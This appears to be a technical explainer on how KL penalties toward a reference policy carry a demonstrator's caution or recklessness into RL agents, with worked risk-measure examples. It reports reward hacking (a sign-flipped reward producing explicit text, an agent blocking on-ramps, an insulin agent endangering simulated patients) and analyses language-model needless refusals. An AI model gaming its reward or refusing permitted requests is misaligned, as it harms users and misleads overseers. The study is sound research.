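# How training an agent to stay close to a demonstrator passes on the demonstrator's attitude to risk

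## Background: why agents are trained to stay close to an existing policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent often has an example to work from, such as recordings of human drivers, clinicians' records of the treatments they gave, or an earlier version of a language model that can already write passable answers. Engineers then commonly train the agent both to score highly and to stay close to the example. There are sound technical reasons for staying close, which differ between kinds of training. But the example has its own degree of caution or recklessness, and as a side effect the agent takes on some of that too.

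### Policies, rewards and demonstrators

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a driver behind a slow lorry, a policy might give a probability of 0.9 to waiting and 0.1 to overtaking. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), so the policy gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens.

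The reward is a number that the agent receives for taking an action in a situation, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Most formulations discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Both the policy and the world involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. Standard training maximises the expected return, which *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) defines as the average return over all the runs a policy can produce, weighted by their probability. A policy with steady, modest returns can have the same average as one that mixes high returns with rare, very low ones.

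The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour produced the training data. The data contain only situations and the actions the demonstrator took in them. To turn the data into a policy, engineers use behaviour cloning. They show a model each recorded situation, let it assign probabilities to the possible actions, and adjust it to raise the probability of the action the demonstrator chose. The procedure uses no reward. For language models, it is called supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that, when applied to text, the procedure does not distinguish an invented fact from an odd choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

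A frozen copy of the cloned model often serves as the reference policy, the fixed policy that training penalises the agent for leaving.

### Measuring and pricing the distance

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two policies P and Q in the same situation it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

where the sum runs over the actions a. The unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the reference policy waits behind the lorry with probability 0.9 and overtakes with probability 0.1, while the agent does each half the time. Then

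KL(agent ‖ reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

Swapping the two policies gives 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.368 nats, so the order matters. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with the agent first, the divergence is large when the agent often does what the reference policy rarely does. It is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. With the reference first, the divergence is large when the agent rarely does something that the reference policy does often.

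Behaviour cloning minimises KL(demonstrator ‖ agent), which is the average of ln demonstrator(a) minus the average of ln agent(a), both taken over the demonstrator's actions. Training changes only the second average, so lowering the divergence means raising the average log-probability that the agent assigns to the recorded actions.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty usually puts the agent first and combines the divergence with the reward:

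maximise: expected reward − β · KL(agent ‖ reference)

The penalty strength β is the amount of reward the agent loses per nat of divergence from the reference policy. With β = 2, the half-and-half driver loses 1.02 units, so the change is worthwhile only if it brings in at least that much more reward than the reference driver gets. At β = 0 the agent maximizes reward alone, and a very large β keeps it very close to the reference policy. In between, the best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted towards high reward.

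Training software usually estimates the full sum from the actions the agent takes. For each action, it subtracts from the reward β times the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the reference policy's. In the lorry example, overtaking lowers the reward by 1.609β and waiting raises it by 0.588β, so the average penalty is 0.511β. In language models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty applies to every token, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. Some engineers choose a target distance from the reference policy and adjust β to reach it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) raised β when their model's distance exceeded the target and lowered it when the distance fell short. Their target was 10 nats for one writing task and 6 for another.

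### Language models and faulty reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of this objective, and Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) divides RLHF into three stages. First, engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations and freeze a copy of either the fine-tuned or the pretrained model as the reference policy. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. A one-point gap between two scores means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase its reward model score minus the KL penalty.

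The reward model is the weak point because it learns from a limited set of comparisons between familiar kinds of answers, and its scores for unfamiliar text can be badly wrong. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of agents to summarise Reddit posts, using different penalty strengths, and asked people to judge the results. Mild optimisation improved the summaries. As the agents moved further from the reference policy, people's ratings fell while the predicted scores did not, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a language model for continuing stories in a positive tone, and with no penalty it produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the agent near the region where the reward model was trained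 and where the quality of the language is known to be reasonable.

The same failure also occurs outside language. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents on imperfect rewards in five settings, then scored them on the reward the designers wanted, or a stand-in for it. Without a penalty, every agent scored below the reference policy, which it could have copied. In a traffic simulator that rewarded average speed, the agents' cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp never moved. With a KL penalty on action probabilities, at its best strength, the traffic agent and a language model both scored above the reference policy, but an agent that dosed insulin did not improve on it.

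Keeping a language model close to an existing policy also keeps its answers varied and helps it retain earlier abilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists variety as a purpose alongside preventing reward hacking (scoring well on the stated reward while failing at the real aim). In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), further training on chat without a closeness penalty reduced a small model's average mathematics score from 45.9 to 4.1. With a penalty, the score fell only to 34.4, but the model's chat ability improved less.

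The penalty is widely used, but it is unclear how much it contributes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a "gold" reward model stood in for true human judgement. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold model's score was the same whatever the penalty strength, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. This result may have been sensitive to the training settings. Some recent work on reasoning drops the penalty altogether. The training in *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the model has to discover habits, such as answering at once or cutting its reasoning short, that the starting model rarely shows and the penalty would discourage.

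### Demonstrations as a remedy for slow exploration

In robotics and games, a sound reward can still be very hard to find. An agent that starts by acting randomly learns nothing until it reaches a reward by chance. If the reward comes only after twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options, a random agent reaches it about once in a million attempts, while a policy that gets each choice right nine times in ten reaches it about once in eight.

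Demonstrations supply such a policy. Engineers clone the demonstrator and use the clone as the reference policy in the penalty, or they add the cloning objective to the reward objective. According to Tirumala and colleagues, this narrows the set of behaviours that the agent has to search. They cite an agent for the strategy game StarCraft whose success relied on skills extracted from expert human play. A useful reference policy must be broad enough to include good solutions and narrow enough to make the search manageable.

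The algorithm's design determines whether the demonstrator's influence lasts beyond the search. Some algorithms update the reference policy as the agent changes, which limits the size of each training step but does not necessarily constrain the final policy. A fixed reference policy influences the agent throughout training and therefore also shapes the final policy. A reference policy that gives every action equal probability passes on no demonstrator's habits and only discourages the agent from settling on a single action.

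### Offline learning and untried actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to earn reward from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without trying any actions itself. For example, a hospital has records of the doses its doctors gave, but it cannot let a half-trained program try other doses on patients. Even if every record includes an accurate reward, the agent has no outcomes for actions that nobody took.

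The trouble arises in the estimation of values. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return that will follow each action in each situation, and they update it by the rule

value of this action ← reward received + γ · value of the agent's next action.

The next action is the one the agent would choose, which may not appear in the data. A neural network then has to estimate its value by extrapolating from other cases. Some estimates are too high and some too low, but the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it favours overestimates. The update rule then passes the error back to earlier situations. An agent that can act in the world corrects the estimate when it tries the overrated action and receives less reward than estimated, but an offline agent can't try the action.

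Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same records, but only one of them collected the records as it learned. The other, the offline agent, did much worse in every trial. In another test, an offline agent given a million steps of expert behaviour soon drifted to actions the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported a similar problem in Atari video games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data. As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues propose considering only actions that resemble those in the data and picking the highest-valued among them. Other offline methods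 penalise distance from the data instead.

### Distance and danger

Closeness to the reference policy is thus a reason to trust the agent's scores, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent's behaviour is safe. Suppose a reference driver waits half the time and overtakes half the time. An agent that waits nine times in ten and an agent that overtakes nine times in ten are both 0.368 nats from the reference policy, so they receive the same penalty, although the first has become more careful and the second more dangerous. If the reference driver already leans one way, the penalties differ, but only because of the driver's habits. When the driver waits nine times in ten, an agent that always waits is penalised for 0.105 nats and an agent that always overtakes is penalised for 2.303. When the driver overtakes nine times in ten, the two figures are swapped.

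A penalty of this kind can keep a model's text fluent without keeping its content acceptable, as an accident at OpenAI showed. Ziegler and colleagues report that a software bug reversed the sign of the reward while the training still pulled the model towards natural language. Human raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so overnight the model learned to write only that, in fluent prose, even when the prompt was innocent.

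An agent can also stay close to the reference policy and still do serious harm. In the diabetes simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, the stated reward favoured spending less on insulin. An agent whose action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy gave slightly less insulin each time, and the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Measuring distance over the situations an agent reaches, as well as the actions it takes, gave better results there, but it does not always separate good departures from bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applied such a measure to three policies in four small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. In two of the four worlds, with KL as the measure, no penalty weight in any of ten training runs ranked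 the policy trained on the true reward above both others.

Some accounts of the penalty assume that the reference policy is safe. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give the need to stay near "a known safe policy" as one motive for it. This is a good motive when the reference policy is safe. But Stiennon and colleagues remark that imitating human driving may be substantially less safe than driving to satisfy human preferences, and there is no guarantee that the policy behind a clinic's records or an earlier version of a language model is safe either. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, regardless of whether a departure makes behaviour safer or more dangerous. It is therefore unclear how much of an agent's behaviour around danger comes from its reward, and how much from a demonstrator whose attitude to risk nobody chose.

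## What a demonstrator's risk attitude is, and what the data reveal of it

A demonstrator may avoid a dangerous action because they dislike risk, overestimate the danger, are following a rule, lack the skill to carry the action out, or fear blame if it fails. The records show how often the demonstrator avoided the action, but usually not why. An agent trained on these records learns that frequency, but whether it still makes sense in new conditions depends on the demonstrator's reason.

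### A safe action and two gambles

In a small example, a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which always yields 1, and a gamble. The good version of the gamble yields 3 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, so its average is 0.9 · 3 − 0.1 · 10 = 1.7. The bad version has the same odds but yields −20 instead of −10, so its average is 0.7. A cautious demonstrator gambles 2% of the time and a reckless one 90%.

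Refusing the good gamble out of caution lowers the average score by 0.7 points, and taking the bad one out of recklessness lowers it by 0.3.

### Three measures of risk attitude

Risk attitude is how someone weighs the average outcome against spread or bad extremes when the odds are known. Economists often measure it with the certainty equivalent. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) defines this as the sure amount a person would accept in place of a gamble. A person's certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff if they are risk-averse, equal to it if they are risk-neutral, and above it if they are risk-seeking.

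Expected utility theory explains the gap with a utility function u, which converts each outcome into its worth to the person. The person maximises the average of u(outcome). If u is concave, each extra point is worth less than the one before, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and the person is risk-averse. The person is risk-neutral if u is a straight line and risk-seeking if it is convex. For example, with u(x) = 1 − exp(−0.1x), the good gamble has an expected utility of 0.061 and the safe action 0.095. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 0.63, so this person takes the certain 1.

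A simpler measure subtracts a charge for spread:

value = mean − (λ/2) · variance

A positive λ describes risk aversion, zero describes risk neutrality and a negative λ describes risk seeking. The good gamble has a variance of 15.21 and the bad one 47.61. The weakness of this measure is that it also penalises unexpectedly high payoffs. With λ = 0.35, a coin toss that pays either 2 or 20 has a value of −3.2, so the formula ranks a guaranteed payoff of 1 above a toss that always pays more than 1.

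Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. For the good gamble, CVaR at 10% is −10, because the worst tenth of cases are all disasters. At 20%, half of those cases are disasters and half are wins, which gives −3.5. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, 1.7. Someone who ranks options by CVaR prefers the safe action to the good gamble at every level below 65%. CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, a class that Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) use in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. Every measure in the class satisfies the condition that failed in the coin toss example: an option that never turns out worse than another cannot count as riskier. A drawback of CVaR is that it does not depend on outcomes outside the tail. At the 10% level, the good gamble's CVaR would still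 be −10 if its prize were 3,000.

A single number rarely describes a person's attitude to risk in all circumstances. Zhu and colleagues describe a well-documented pattern in which people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Attitudes also shift with what a person has already won. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step decision problem with monetary rewards. Ten of them chose differently depending on how much they had collected so far. If the records omit those earlier winnings, a cloned policy can only average the choices people made at different levels of winnings.

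### Several explanations for one frequency

People do not always choose the option they value most, so analysts need a model of inconsistent choice. The usual one is softmax, which Rawat and Rust (2026) derive in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For two actions it is

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp((value of safe action − value of gamble) / τ))

The temperature τ sets how inconsistent the choices are. When τ is near zero, the person almost always takes the better option, and when it is very high, the choice is close to a coin toss. In economics, the apparent randomness represents considerations known to the person but not to the analyst.

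At τ = 0.5, a demonstrator gambles 2% of the time if the gamble has a value of about −0.95. Very different people can arrive at that value for the good gamble:

- A risk-neutral person who believes that disaster has probability q values the gamble at 3 − 13q. This is −0.95 when q is about 0.30, three times the true chance.
- A person with correct beliefs who maximises mean minus (λ/2) times variance values it at 1.7 − 7.605λ. This is −0.95 when λ is about 0.35.
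- A person with correct beliefs who maximises CVaR fits at a level of about 33%. Disasters are 10% of all cases, so they make up 30% of the worst third.

The first person gives each outcome the same weight as the third does, although one of them has the odds wrong and the other has them right. They also agree about the bad gamble, and we can't tell them apart by changing the size of the prize or the loss, as long as the odds stay the same and the loss remains the worse outcome.

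The mistaken belief need not be confident. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is between 5% and 30%, and plans for the worst case, behaves exactly like the person who is sure of 30%. This is pessimism, which means giving an action a low value because its results are not well known. The Ellsberg paradox, which Singh and colleagues describe, shows that people respond to not knowing the odds. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. Most people choose the first urn when offered $10 for drawing a red ball, and choose it again when offered $10 for a black one. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, because the urn would have to hold fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones.

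A demonstrator may also follow a hard safety rule, which forbids an action instead of weighing it. The person who maximises CVaR at 33% would prefer the gamble if its prize rose from 3 to 6. Someone who refuses ever to risk a loss of 10 would still avoid it, and gambles 2% of the time only by mistake. An unskilled demonstrator can gamble just as rarely without disliking risk or misjudging the odds. If 30% of a clumsy demonstrator's own gambles end in disaster, that person is right to avoid them, though a more skilful agent would not be. Finally, the demonstrator may bear private costs that the reward leaves out. A risk-neutral person with correct beliefs who expects blame worth another 26 points after a disaster also values the gamble at about −0.95.

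The reckless demonstrator is just as hard to interpret. At the same temperature, a risk-neutral person with correct beliefs takes the good gamble 80% of the time. That rate rises to 90% if the person instead believes that disaster has a 7% chance, has a slight taste for risk (λ = −0.05), or chooses more consistently, with a temperature of 0.32. In the last case the demonstrator is not reckless at all, but we could tell only from their choices on the bad gamble.

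### Why the cause matters under new odds

The explanations predict the same choices in the recorded situations but different choices in others. The table shows how often each version of the cautious demonstrator would gamble after each of three separate changes. In the first, the demonstrator learns that the good gamble ends in disaster 10% of the time for most people. In the second, the demonstrator knows that safer equipment has divided everyone's chance of disaster by ten. In the third, the gamble is a fair coin toss that gains 10 or loses 4 (an average gain of 3), and losing brings no blame.

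| Reason for gambling 2% of the time | Learns the usual odds | Safer equipment | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes disaster has a 30% chance | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.35 | 2% | 96% | almost never |
| CVaR over the worst 33% | 2% | 96% | almost never |
| Rule against risking a loss of 10 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Own failure rate of 30% | 2% | 96% | 98% |
| Blame worth 26 after a disaster | 2% | 96% | 98% |

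Behaviour cloning copies how often the demonstrator gambles without learning which of these rows explains it. If the cloned policy's inputs do not register the safer equipment, it will still gamble 2% of the time, when five of the six demonstrators would have switched to 96%. Even a designer who wants to respect the demonstrator's attitude has to know why the demonstrator gambles so rarely. Under the usual odds, an agent that corrected the first person's mistake would gamble 80% of the time, while one that honoured the second person's preference would hardly gamble at all.

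Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward, or some other motive, that would explain the recorded behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, a policy contains fewer numbers than the combination of rewards, beliefs and discounting that produced it, so many combinations fit it perfectly. For example, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often the demonstrator chose it always reproduces the behaviour exactly, but doesn't explain it. Rewards that predict the same behaviour in the original environment can predict different behaviour when the odds change.

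Analysts usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that demonstrators know the true odds, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. In the example, it would lead an analyst to classify the mistaken person as risk-averse. When the reward is known, analysts can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis servers, where the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the choice of serve reveals what the players believe about their chances. Circumstances missing from the records cause a similar problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that the inferred reward can then include the effects of beliefs and constraints.

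An inference method that handles chance badly adds errors of its own. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test for this, in which a long path always reaches a goal worth 1 and a shortcut leads with equal probability to the goal or to a loss of 100. Some methods are built on the assumption that a demonstrator can choose the sequence of events with the highest reward, including events decided by chance. That sequence is taking the shortcut and reaching the goal, so such a method may infer that the reward favours the risky path even from demonstrations in which an expert takes the safe one.

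### Inferring the attitude from behaviour

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is risk-neutral. Risk-sensitive versions drop this assumption and infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk as well. Singh and colleagues, extending earlier work led by Anirudha Majumdar, rely on a theorem that anyone who uses a coherent risk measure behaves as if they were considering a set of possible odds and preparing for the worst of them. They call this set the risk envelope. It contains only the true odds for a risk-neutral person with correct beliefs, and all possible odds for someone who cares only about the worst case.

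The simplest version of the method assumes that the analyst knows how bad each outcome is for the demonstrator. It starts with every possible set of odds. For each recorded action, it discards the odds that are too pessimistic for that action to have been the best available. The odds that remain form an envelope that shrinks towards the demonstrator's own. In a simulated control problem with three possible disturbances, this envelope was close to the true one after about 20 recorded situations.

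Singh and colleagues then used a related statistical method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person followed an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car carried on, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide training data and another to test the predictions.

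The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind. The inferred envelope gave braking a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, though the true value was 0.3. A model that allowed for this predicted the driver's following distance with 22% less error than a risk-neutral model, and relative speed with 23% less. The two models put similar weights on distance, speed and smoothness, so the improvement did not come from attributing different goals to the driver. Another driver, who stayed about three car lengths behind, seemed risk-neutral, and the two models predicted that person's driving about equally well. Across all ten drivers, the error in predicted following distance fell by 3% to 22%.

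These results show that a minute of behaviour can improve predictions of similar behaviour, but not why the cautious driver hung back. The risk envelope is designed to combine dislike of risk with uncertainty about the odds, and the paper acknowledges that the experiment allows either reading, since the drivers had some opportunity to learn the odds by watching. A driver who knew there was a 30% chance of braking but cared mostly about the worst cases could produce the same envelope as one who misjudged the chance. Coherent measures can represent risk aversion and risk neutrality but not a taste for risk, which can therefore appear in the envelope only as optimism about the odds.

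Lazzati and Metelli model the task as a known reward and the demonstrator's attitude to risk as an unknown utility function. They prove that behaviour in one environment is generally consistent with many utility functions. Two utility functions that fit the same demonstrations can have entirely different optimal policies once the odds or the rewards change. In principle, seeing the optimal behaviour for every possible combination of odds and rewards would identify the utility function uniquely. No real dataset comes near that, and the proof assumes a demonstrator who makes no mistakes and knows the odds.

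Asking well-chosen questions is more practical. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a person two portfolios at a time, state the probabilities of the gains and losses, and use each answer to choose the next question. The method starts from a finite list of candidate risk measures, because some measures rank the available options identically and no choice could separate them. Any two candidates rank some pair of options in opposite orders, unless one is a rescaled copy of the other. Even if the person sometimes answers inconsistently, the chance of settling on the wrong candidate falls roughly exponentially with the number of questions. In the running example, the coin toss that pays 2 or 20 separates two attitudes, because the person who maximises CVaR at 33% takes it 88% of the time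 and the person who dislikes variance almost never does. Stating the odds also removes much of the doubt about what the person believes the odds to be, which recordings of drivers or doctors cannot do.

Other methods fix part of the risk attitude beforehand. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) fits a value function based on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Singh and colleagues object that the right form of such a function is hard to know in advance. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) infer how the demonstrator's rewards vary by chance, but they choose the risk measure themselves, using CVaR at 5% in their main experiments. The resulting agent's caution comes from that choice, whatever the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

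None of these methods can distinguish clumsiness from fear of blame, the last two rows of the table, using only the demonstrator's choices about the gamble. An analyst would also have to let a skilled colleague carry out the gamble, or promise the demonstrator that nobody will learn who chose it.

### A clear junction and a harmless request

Suppose that a driver waits at a junction although the car's camera shows no traffic. This is risk aversion only if the driver knows how small the chance of a collision is and still prefers the certain delay. The driver may instead have a worse view than the camera and be uncertain about the odds. An employer may require a three-second stop. A novice who pulls away slowly is right to wait for a longer gap than a quicker agent would need. A learner with an examiner in the next seat may wait because a mistake would mean failing the test, a consequence that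 an automated car does not face. Recordings of one junction cannot distinguish these explanations, but recordings of the same driver with better and worse views, and with and without the examiner, would rule out some of them.

The same distinctions apply to a language model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, although for a model they describe patterns of behaviour and not necessarily motives like a person's. If the model answers when the user writes "stop" instead of "kill", it refused because it misread the request. That is a lack of skill rather than a risk attitude, because changing the word changes neither the odds nor the stakes. If the model refuses every request that touches on a topic, however small the chance of harm, it behaves as though it followed a hard rule.

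Scoring in training plays the role of blame for a model. If raters deduct 10 points for a harmful answer and 1 point for a needless refusal, a risk-neutral model scores best by refusing whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in eleven. It would therefore refuse every request that has a 10% chance of being harmful, and nine out of ten of those refusals would be needless.

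## How a KL penalty carries caution or recklessness into the agent

An agent trained with a KL penalty gets its behaviour from the reward and the reference policy. For a single decision, a few lines of algebra show exactly how the two combine and how much of a demonstrator's caution or recklessness remains after training.

### The best policy under the penalty

Write P(a) for the agent's probability of taking action a, Q(a) for the reference policy's probability, and r(a) for the action's average reward. The training objective is

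Σ P(a) · r(a) − β · Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Since r(a) equals β · ln exp(r(a)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

−β · Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / [ Q(a) · exp(r(a)/β) ] )

The products Q(a) · exp(r(a)/β) are positive but do not usually add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

P*(a) = Q(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

With this substitution, the objective becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(P ‖ P*)

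The agent's choices do not affect the first term. The second term is a penalty that is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is the single best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the same solution for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat a whole answer as one action and the reference policy as a prior belief that the reward updates.

The best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. An extra β of reward multiplies an action's weight by about 2.72. The factor depends only on the average reward, so two gambles with the same average get the same factor even if only one of them can end in disaster. Any dislike of spread in rewards, or taste for it, that the trained agent shows comes from the reference policy.

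When we compare two actions, Z cancels out:

ln( P*(gamble) / P*(safe) ) = ln( Q(gamble) / Q(safe) ) + ( r(gamble) − r(safe) ) / β

The left-hand side is the agent's log-odds of gambling, which is zero when it gambles half the time and negative when it gambles less. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this equation to explain why language models lose variety in training. The equation matters for risk because the effect of the reward is added to the reference policy's lean toward or away from gambling, so the reward can outweigh that lean but never removes it.

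### One reward, two students

Suppose engineers clone the cautious demonstrator, who gambles 2% of the time, and the reckless one, who gambles 90% of the time. Each demonstrator takes the good gamble as often as the bad one. The engineers then train one agent against each clone, using the same reward and the same β. We call these agents the cautious student and the reckless student.

The cautious demonstrator's odds of gambling are 1:49. The good gamble yields 0.7 more than the safe action on average, so at β = 0.5 the reward multiplies the odds by exp(0.7/0.5), or 4.06. The cautious student's odds become about 1:12, and it gambles 7.6% of the time. The reckless student's odds rise from 9:1 to about 36:1, and it gambles 97% of the time.

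The bad gamble yields 0.3 less on average than the safe action, so the reward multiplies the odds of gambling by exp(−0.3/0.5), or 0.55. That lowers the reckless student's odds to 4.9 to 1, so it still gambles 83% of the time. In a thousand such decisions, it would lose 20 points about 83 times, while the cautious student would do so about once.

The reward term is the same for both students, so it cancels when we subtract the cautious student's log-odds of gambling from the reckless student's. That leaves the difference between the demonstrators' log-odds, ln 9 − ln(1/49) = 6.09, which means the reckless student's odds of gambling are 441 times the cautious student's. This holds for any reward and penalty strength, as long as both students train with the same ones.

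Even when the gap in log-odds is constant, the gap in behaviour can be large or small. The table shows how often each student gambles at different penalty strengths.

| β | Good gamble, cautious student | Good gamble, reckless student | Bad gamble, cautious student | Bad gamble, reckless student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2% | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 93% | 1.7% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 97% | 1.1% | 83% |
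| 0.18 | 50% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 96% | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 2.2% |

At β = 0.1, the students behave almost alike on the good gamble but still differ by 31 percentage points on the bad one. An engineer who compared them only on the good gamble would wrongly conclude that the demonstrators no longer mattered.

GX-Chen and colleagues give a rule that two actions become equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference between the logarithms of their reference probabilities. For the cautious student and the good gamble, that β is 0.7/ln 49, or about 0.18. The reckless student stops favouring the bad gamble at β = 0.3/ln 9, or about 0.14. They tested the rule in a small simulation with two good options, one of them better rewarded but rarer under the reference policy. According to the rule, the switch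 would come at a β of about 0.13, and the trained policy changed its preference between 0.15 and 0.10.

### When the reward cannot outweigh the reference policy

Language model training often uses a much smaller β. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward option by more than 10^43. Hardly any reference policy favors the other option strongly enough to offset that.

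But this applies only if the two actions earn different rewards. When the rewards are equal, the second term of the equation is zero, and the best agent keeps the reference policy's ratio at every β. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point whenever its program passes the tests, whether or not it backed up the user's files first. If the reference policy skips the backup nine times out of ten when it writes a working program, the best agent will too. Lowering β does not help, because backing up the files earns no extra reward.

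An accurate reward does not remove the reference policy's bias either. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a reward model that captures human preferences perfectly. With β = 1, the trained agent matches those preferences only if the reference policy was equally likely to give either response. Suppose people prefer a direct answer to a refusal 70% of the time, but the reference policy gives the direct answer only 10% of the time. The trained agent would then give it 21% of the time. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not fix this.

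A strong penalty can do no harm or a lot of harm, depending on what the reference policy already does. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares the penalty with a method that replays correct solutions found during training. On a task called PantryPlan, with the penalty set at β = 0.3, the small model kept its initial wide variety of answers and found a correct one within eight attempts on 83% of problems, against 80% with replay. On a task called MathIR, the same penalty reduced this success rate to 21%, against 82% with replay.

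### The share of risk aversion passed on

The log-odds equation also gives a formula for how much of a demonstrator's risk aversion the agent inherits. The formula is an original calculation, not a published result. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses by softmax at temperature τ and values each option at its mean minus (λ/2) times its variance. It also assumes that the clone is exact and that the agent's reward is the payoff itself.

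Let Δm be the gamble's mean minus the safe action's mean, and Δv the same difference in variance. The demonstrator's log-odds of gambling are

( Δm − (λ/2) · Δv ) / τ

Training adds Δm/β, so the agent's log-odds are

Δm · (1/τ + 1/β) − (λ/2) · Δv / τ

Taking out the common factor 1/τ + 1/β gives

( Δm − (λ′/2) · Δv ) / τ′, where λ′ = λ · β/(β + τ) and τ′ = βτ/(β + τ)

The agent therefore behaves like another softmax chooser, with a fraction β/(β + τ) of the demonstrator's risk aversion. Its temperature τ′ is lower than both τ and β, so its choices are more consistent than the demonstrator's.

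In the running example, a demonstrator with λ = 0.35 and τ = 0.5 takes the good gamble 2% of the time. At β = 0.5, the student inherits half of this risk aversion, so λ′ is about 0.17. The student values the good gamble at about 0.38, compared with −0.95 for the demonstrator and a true average of 1.7. Because 0.38 is still less than the certain payoff of 1, the student usually declines the gamble. At its new temperature of 0.25, it takes the gamble 7.6% of the time, the same result as before. At β = 0.05, only 9% of the aversion would remain, and the student would prefer the gamble.

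The student inherits a taste for risk in the same proportion. A demonstrator with λ = −0.05 and τ = 0.5 takes the good gamble about 90% of the time. At β = 0.5, the student's λ′ is −0.025, half the demonstrator's λ. The bad gamble, which averages 0.7, is then worth 1.30 to the student, so the student prefers it to a certain 1.

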